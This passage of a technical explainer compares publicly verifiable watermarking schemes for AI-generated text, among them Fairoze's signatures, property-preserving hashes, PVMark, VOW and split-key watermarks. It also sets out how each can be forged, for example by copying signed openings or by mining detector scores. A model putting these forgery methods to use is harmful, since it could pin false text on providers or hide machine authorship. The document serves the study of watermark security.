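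Sometimes only one next word is likely. After "Tyrannosaurus", it is almost certainly "Rex", whatever its hash. The software can then accept a wrong bit, and an error-correcting code lets the detector correct up to two such errors.

Anyone with the matching public key can read the bits and check the signature in about a hundredth of a second, without showing the text to the provider. False alarms practically never happen, because a text would have to contain a valid signature by accident.

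The signature gives limited protection against forgery because the provider signs only the opening of the text, which was 16 or 32 characters (a few words) in the tests. Fairoze and colleagues prove that a forged text must share a run of that length with some genuine text. But the hash functions are public, so a forger can copy the opening and signature from a genuine text and have another model write new blocks that carry the same bits. The result passes the check, whatever the new blocks are about. Signing a longer opening would force the forger to copy more, but the blocks after it would still be unsigned.

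The signature also takes up between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens of text in the tests, while the EU's Code of Practice calls for watermarks in texts of just over 200 tokens. The signature is fragile too, because each block's hash depends on all the blocks before it. If an editor changes one character, about half of the bits after it come out wrong. Fairoze and colleagues recommend the scheme only for long texts that nobody has a reason to alter.

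Tests disagree on whether the signature harms the model's output. In Fairoze and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 Turbo graded texts with and without the signature about equally. Luan and colleagues tested a scheme they call PDW, whose description matches this one, and measured a perplexity of 1,885, against 5.1 without a watermark. With the watermark, the model solved 1.4% of maths problems, down from 81%. A maths answer is usually far shorter than the signature, which may explain part of the drop. The small model they used may also have had too few choices of wording to carry the signature's bits.

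### Signatures that tolerate edits

An ordinary signature becomes invalid if the signed message changes at all. One remedy is to sign a summary of the content that barely changes when the content is slightly edited. Fairoze and other colleagues tried this for images in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025). According to Lin and colleagues, the method works if only similar-looking images have similar summaries. But with real summaries, it was easy to find images that looked different and had nearly identical summaries, and a forger could use such an image to pass the check.

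Lin and colleagues avoid this problem for text with a property-preserving hash, a short fingerprint used to check whether two texts differ in only a small share of their bits. No efficient attacker can find two very different texts that pass this check. The software writes the text in blocks, signs each block's fingerprint and hides the fingerprint and signature in the next block. A reader extracts them, checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the previous block.

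Their definition of forgery covers only texts far from all genuine output, so the watermark can also be robust, meaning that every text close to genuine output passes. It can be both unforgeable and robust against an attacker who has the public key. When the checking key is secret, the watermark can survive changes to a fixed share of the bits, but when the key is public, that share shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer. Watermarked text is guaranteed to be indistinguishable from ordinary output only for people who have neither key.

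The last block is not protected against forgery, because it carries a signature for the block before it but no signature covers the last block itself. This gap matters much less in a long chain of blocks than in the original scheme.

A version of the scheme also lets the reader recover the original wording of the signed blocks. This would help against the piggyback attack in which Pang and colleagues changed Alan Turing's birth year. The altered text would still pass, but a reader could see that the model had written 1912.

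These results are mathematical proofs, and a practical version seems far off. The measure of closeness compares texts position by position, so one inserted word can shift everything after it and make two nearly identical texts count as different. Hiding a fingerprint along with each signature would probably take even more text than the original scheme.

### Proving the green count

*PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025) keeps the green-red scheme and its secret key. The key holder runs the usual test and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the text has a certain number of green tokens under the secret key. This proof convinces others that the count is correct without revealing anything else.

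The provider first publishes a commitment to the key, in practice a hash of it. This fixes the key without revealing it, so the provider can't switch keys later to disown a harmful text. For each token in a disputed text, the provider proves that it did two calculations correctly. The first hashes the key, the preceding token and the current token into a number. The second checks whether this number is below a fixed threshold, which makes the token green. Finally, the provider proves that it counted the green tokens correctly. Anyone can calculate the z-score from the count, so that step needs no proof.

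The provider must also prove that the key in these calculations is the one it committed to. Duan and colleagues' published algorithm for the green-red scheme doesn't include this step, but adding it should take only one more hash.

The provider also has to change how it marks text. The original scheme shuffles the whole vocabulary and puts the first part on the green list, which takes a lot of computation to prove. Using a threshold instead colours each token separately, so the green share is only approximately γ. For a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens and γ = 0.25, the share typically differs from 25% by about 0.2 percentage points, which hardly matters. The provider also needs a hash function that suits the arithmetic of the proof, which the common SHA-256 does not.

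With the fastest method tested, setting up and producing a proof took about 16 seconds for 200 tokens and 30 seconds for 2,000. Checking a proof took less than two seconds with every method. The proof for 200 tokens was about 10 kilobytes, or 0.8 kilobytes with a slower method. A 16-second wait per essay would be slow for a teacher with many to check, but it would hardly matter in a court case.

A proof hides the key but reveals the exact green count, so anyone who can request proofs can get scores. Pang and colleagues' attack needed about 590 scores to forge a 200-token text. At 16 seconds per proof, a provider that answered every request would give a forger that many scores in under three hours. The provider could instead prove only that the count exceeds the threshold, or produce proofs only for serious disputes. With the second option, the provider decides which disputes are serious,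 and nobody can force it to produce a proof.

### Checking a text without showing it to the provider

With PVMark, anyone who wants a text checked must hand it over. Luan and colleagues' VOW keeps the text private as well as the key. Colours depend on windows of three tokens, and the person checking gets each window's colour from the provider without revealing the window.

The provider's key is a secret number k. For each window x, the person checking computes a hash H(x), chooses a random number r and sends H(x)^r, which looks random to the provider. The provider raises this to the power k and sends back H(x)^(rk). The person checking undoes the r, which leaves H(x)^k, and hashes the result into a number between 0 and 1. The window's last token is green if this number is below γ. (These powers use a special arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work out k from the answers.)

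The provider also proves that it used the same k for every window and that this k matches its public key, which it published earlier along with the exact rules of the test. The person checking then counts the green tokens on their own computer. The provider can refuse to answer, but it can't give a wrong answer without the proof failing. Anyone who later receives the text and the record of the exchange can repeat the check without the provider.

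VOW works well on fairly short texts. At a strict setting, it flagged 6 of a million unmarked texts and caught 99.4% of marked 200-token texts. It raised perplexity from 5.1 to 6.7, far less than UPV did. Checking 500 tokens took 62 milliseconds, plus the time to send data about 13.5 times the size of the text.

But the person checking learns the colour of every token, and Luan and colleagues show how a forger can use this. At each step, the forger chooses between two likely next tokens, as in the token-by-token forgery described for UPV, but here the forger sees their exact colours. All 1,000 texts they forged this way passed the check, and 300 tokens took about 450 queries. The forged texts had a perplexity of 5.7, against 5.2 for genuine watermarked ones, so they read almost as naturally.

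A VOW provider never sees the text it checks, so it can't watch for users who submit many variations of one text, but it can limit how many requests each account makes. Luan and colleagues designed VOW for organisations that check their own documents. Such organisations have less reason to forge a watermark than someone who wants to embarrass the provider.

### Splitting the key

With PVMark and VOW, nobody can check a text unless the key holder takes part. Milis and colleagues remove this requirement by publishing one of two keys. For each token, the software picks the public or the private key at random, with equal probability, and marks the token with it. The public detector uses only the public key, while the provider's full check uses both.

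With green-red watermarks, the public and private keys each have their own green list. Suppose each key marks half of a 200-token text, with γ = 0.5, and 80% of the tokens it marks are green under that key. Each key's count is then about 130, with 80 green tokens among the 100 it marked and about 50 more by chance among the other 100. If a forger uses the public detector to raise the public count of an unmarked 200-token text to 160, the private count stays near 100. Both texts have a combined count of about 260, but the forged text's two counts differ by about 60.

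The provider tests for this gap, which should be near zero in genuine text because the software chose between the keys at random. The provider swaps the two keys' scores at random positions, recalculates the gap, and repeats this 50,000 times. If the real gap is larger than about 99.9% of the shuffled ones, the provider treats the text as forged. In the example, the shuffled gaps have a standard deviation of about 10, so a gap of 60 is well above the threshold.

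Milis and colleagues ran their main experiment with Gumbel-max sampling. This method has no green list or bonus. The key gives every candidate token a random number, and the software picks the token with the best combination of number and probability. The forger started from the same human answers as in their tests of detector access and replaced words, guided by the public key's score for each token:

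| Words replaced | Fooled the public detector | Fooled the combined score | Fooled the full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.8% | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 56.3% | 22.8% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 99.3% | 84.9% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 0.0% |

More edits make a forgery more likely to pass the public detector but also widen the gap, so a careful forger stops early. When Milis and colleagues let the attacker aim for a public score only moderately beyond the threshold, 44.7% of the forgeries passed the full check.

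The green-red example shows why the figure can get so high. If each test wrongly flags one text in 1,000, a forgery needs a combined count of at least 231 and a gap of less than about 31. A forger who stops at a public count of 131 meets both conditions whenever the private count is above 100, which happens about half the time.

The split also weakens detection of genuine text. In the example, the public count of 130 gives a z-score of 4.2, whereas an unsplit watermark would give 8.5. In the Gumbel-max experiment, the public detector missed 9.0% of genuine texts, which averaged 360 tokens, while a detector using both keys missed 1.7%. With only the first 100 tokens of each text, the public detector caught 25% and the detector using both keys caught 58%.

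Milis and colleagues also built a green-red version with γ = 0.25, δ = 2 and three preceding tokens. They report that its full check, too, caught a large share of the forgeries guided by the public detector. Bashir's *Asymmetric Watermarking for Large Language Models with Public and Private Verification* (IEEE Access, 2026) likewise gives the green-red scheme public and private green tokens but, according to Milis and colleagues, favours one kind more than the other. The two counts would then differ even in genuine text, so a provider couldn't test for forgery by swapping scores at random. It would have to compare the gap between the counts with the gap it expects in genuine text.

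The gap doesn't reveal every kind of forgery. If someone changes a few words of genuine text without using the detector, both scores fall by about the same amount, so the Turing example would pass. A forgery would also pass if the forger learned both halves of the watermark from a large collection of marked text, which is harder when each token's score depends on more preceding tokens.

Milis and colleagues claim only that the provider can notice most forgeries, not that their watermark is unforgeable. Outsiders can't notice forgeries because they don't have the private key, so they would have to trust the provider's denial, as with UPV. With green-red lists, the provider could in principle support its denial with a proof of the private count like the one in PVMark.
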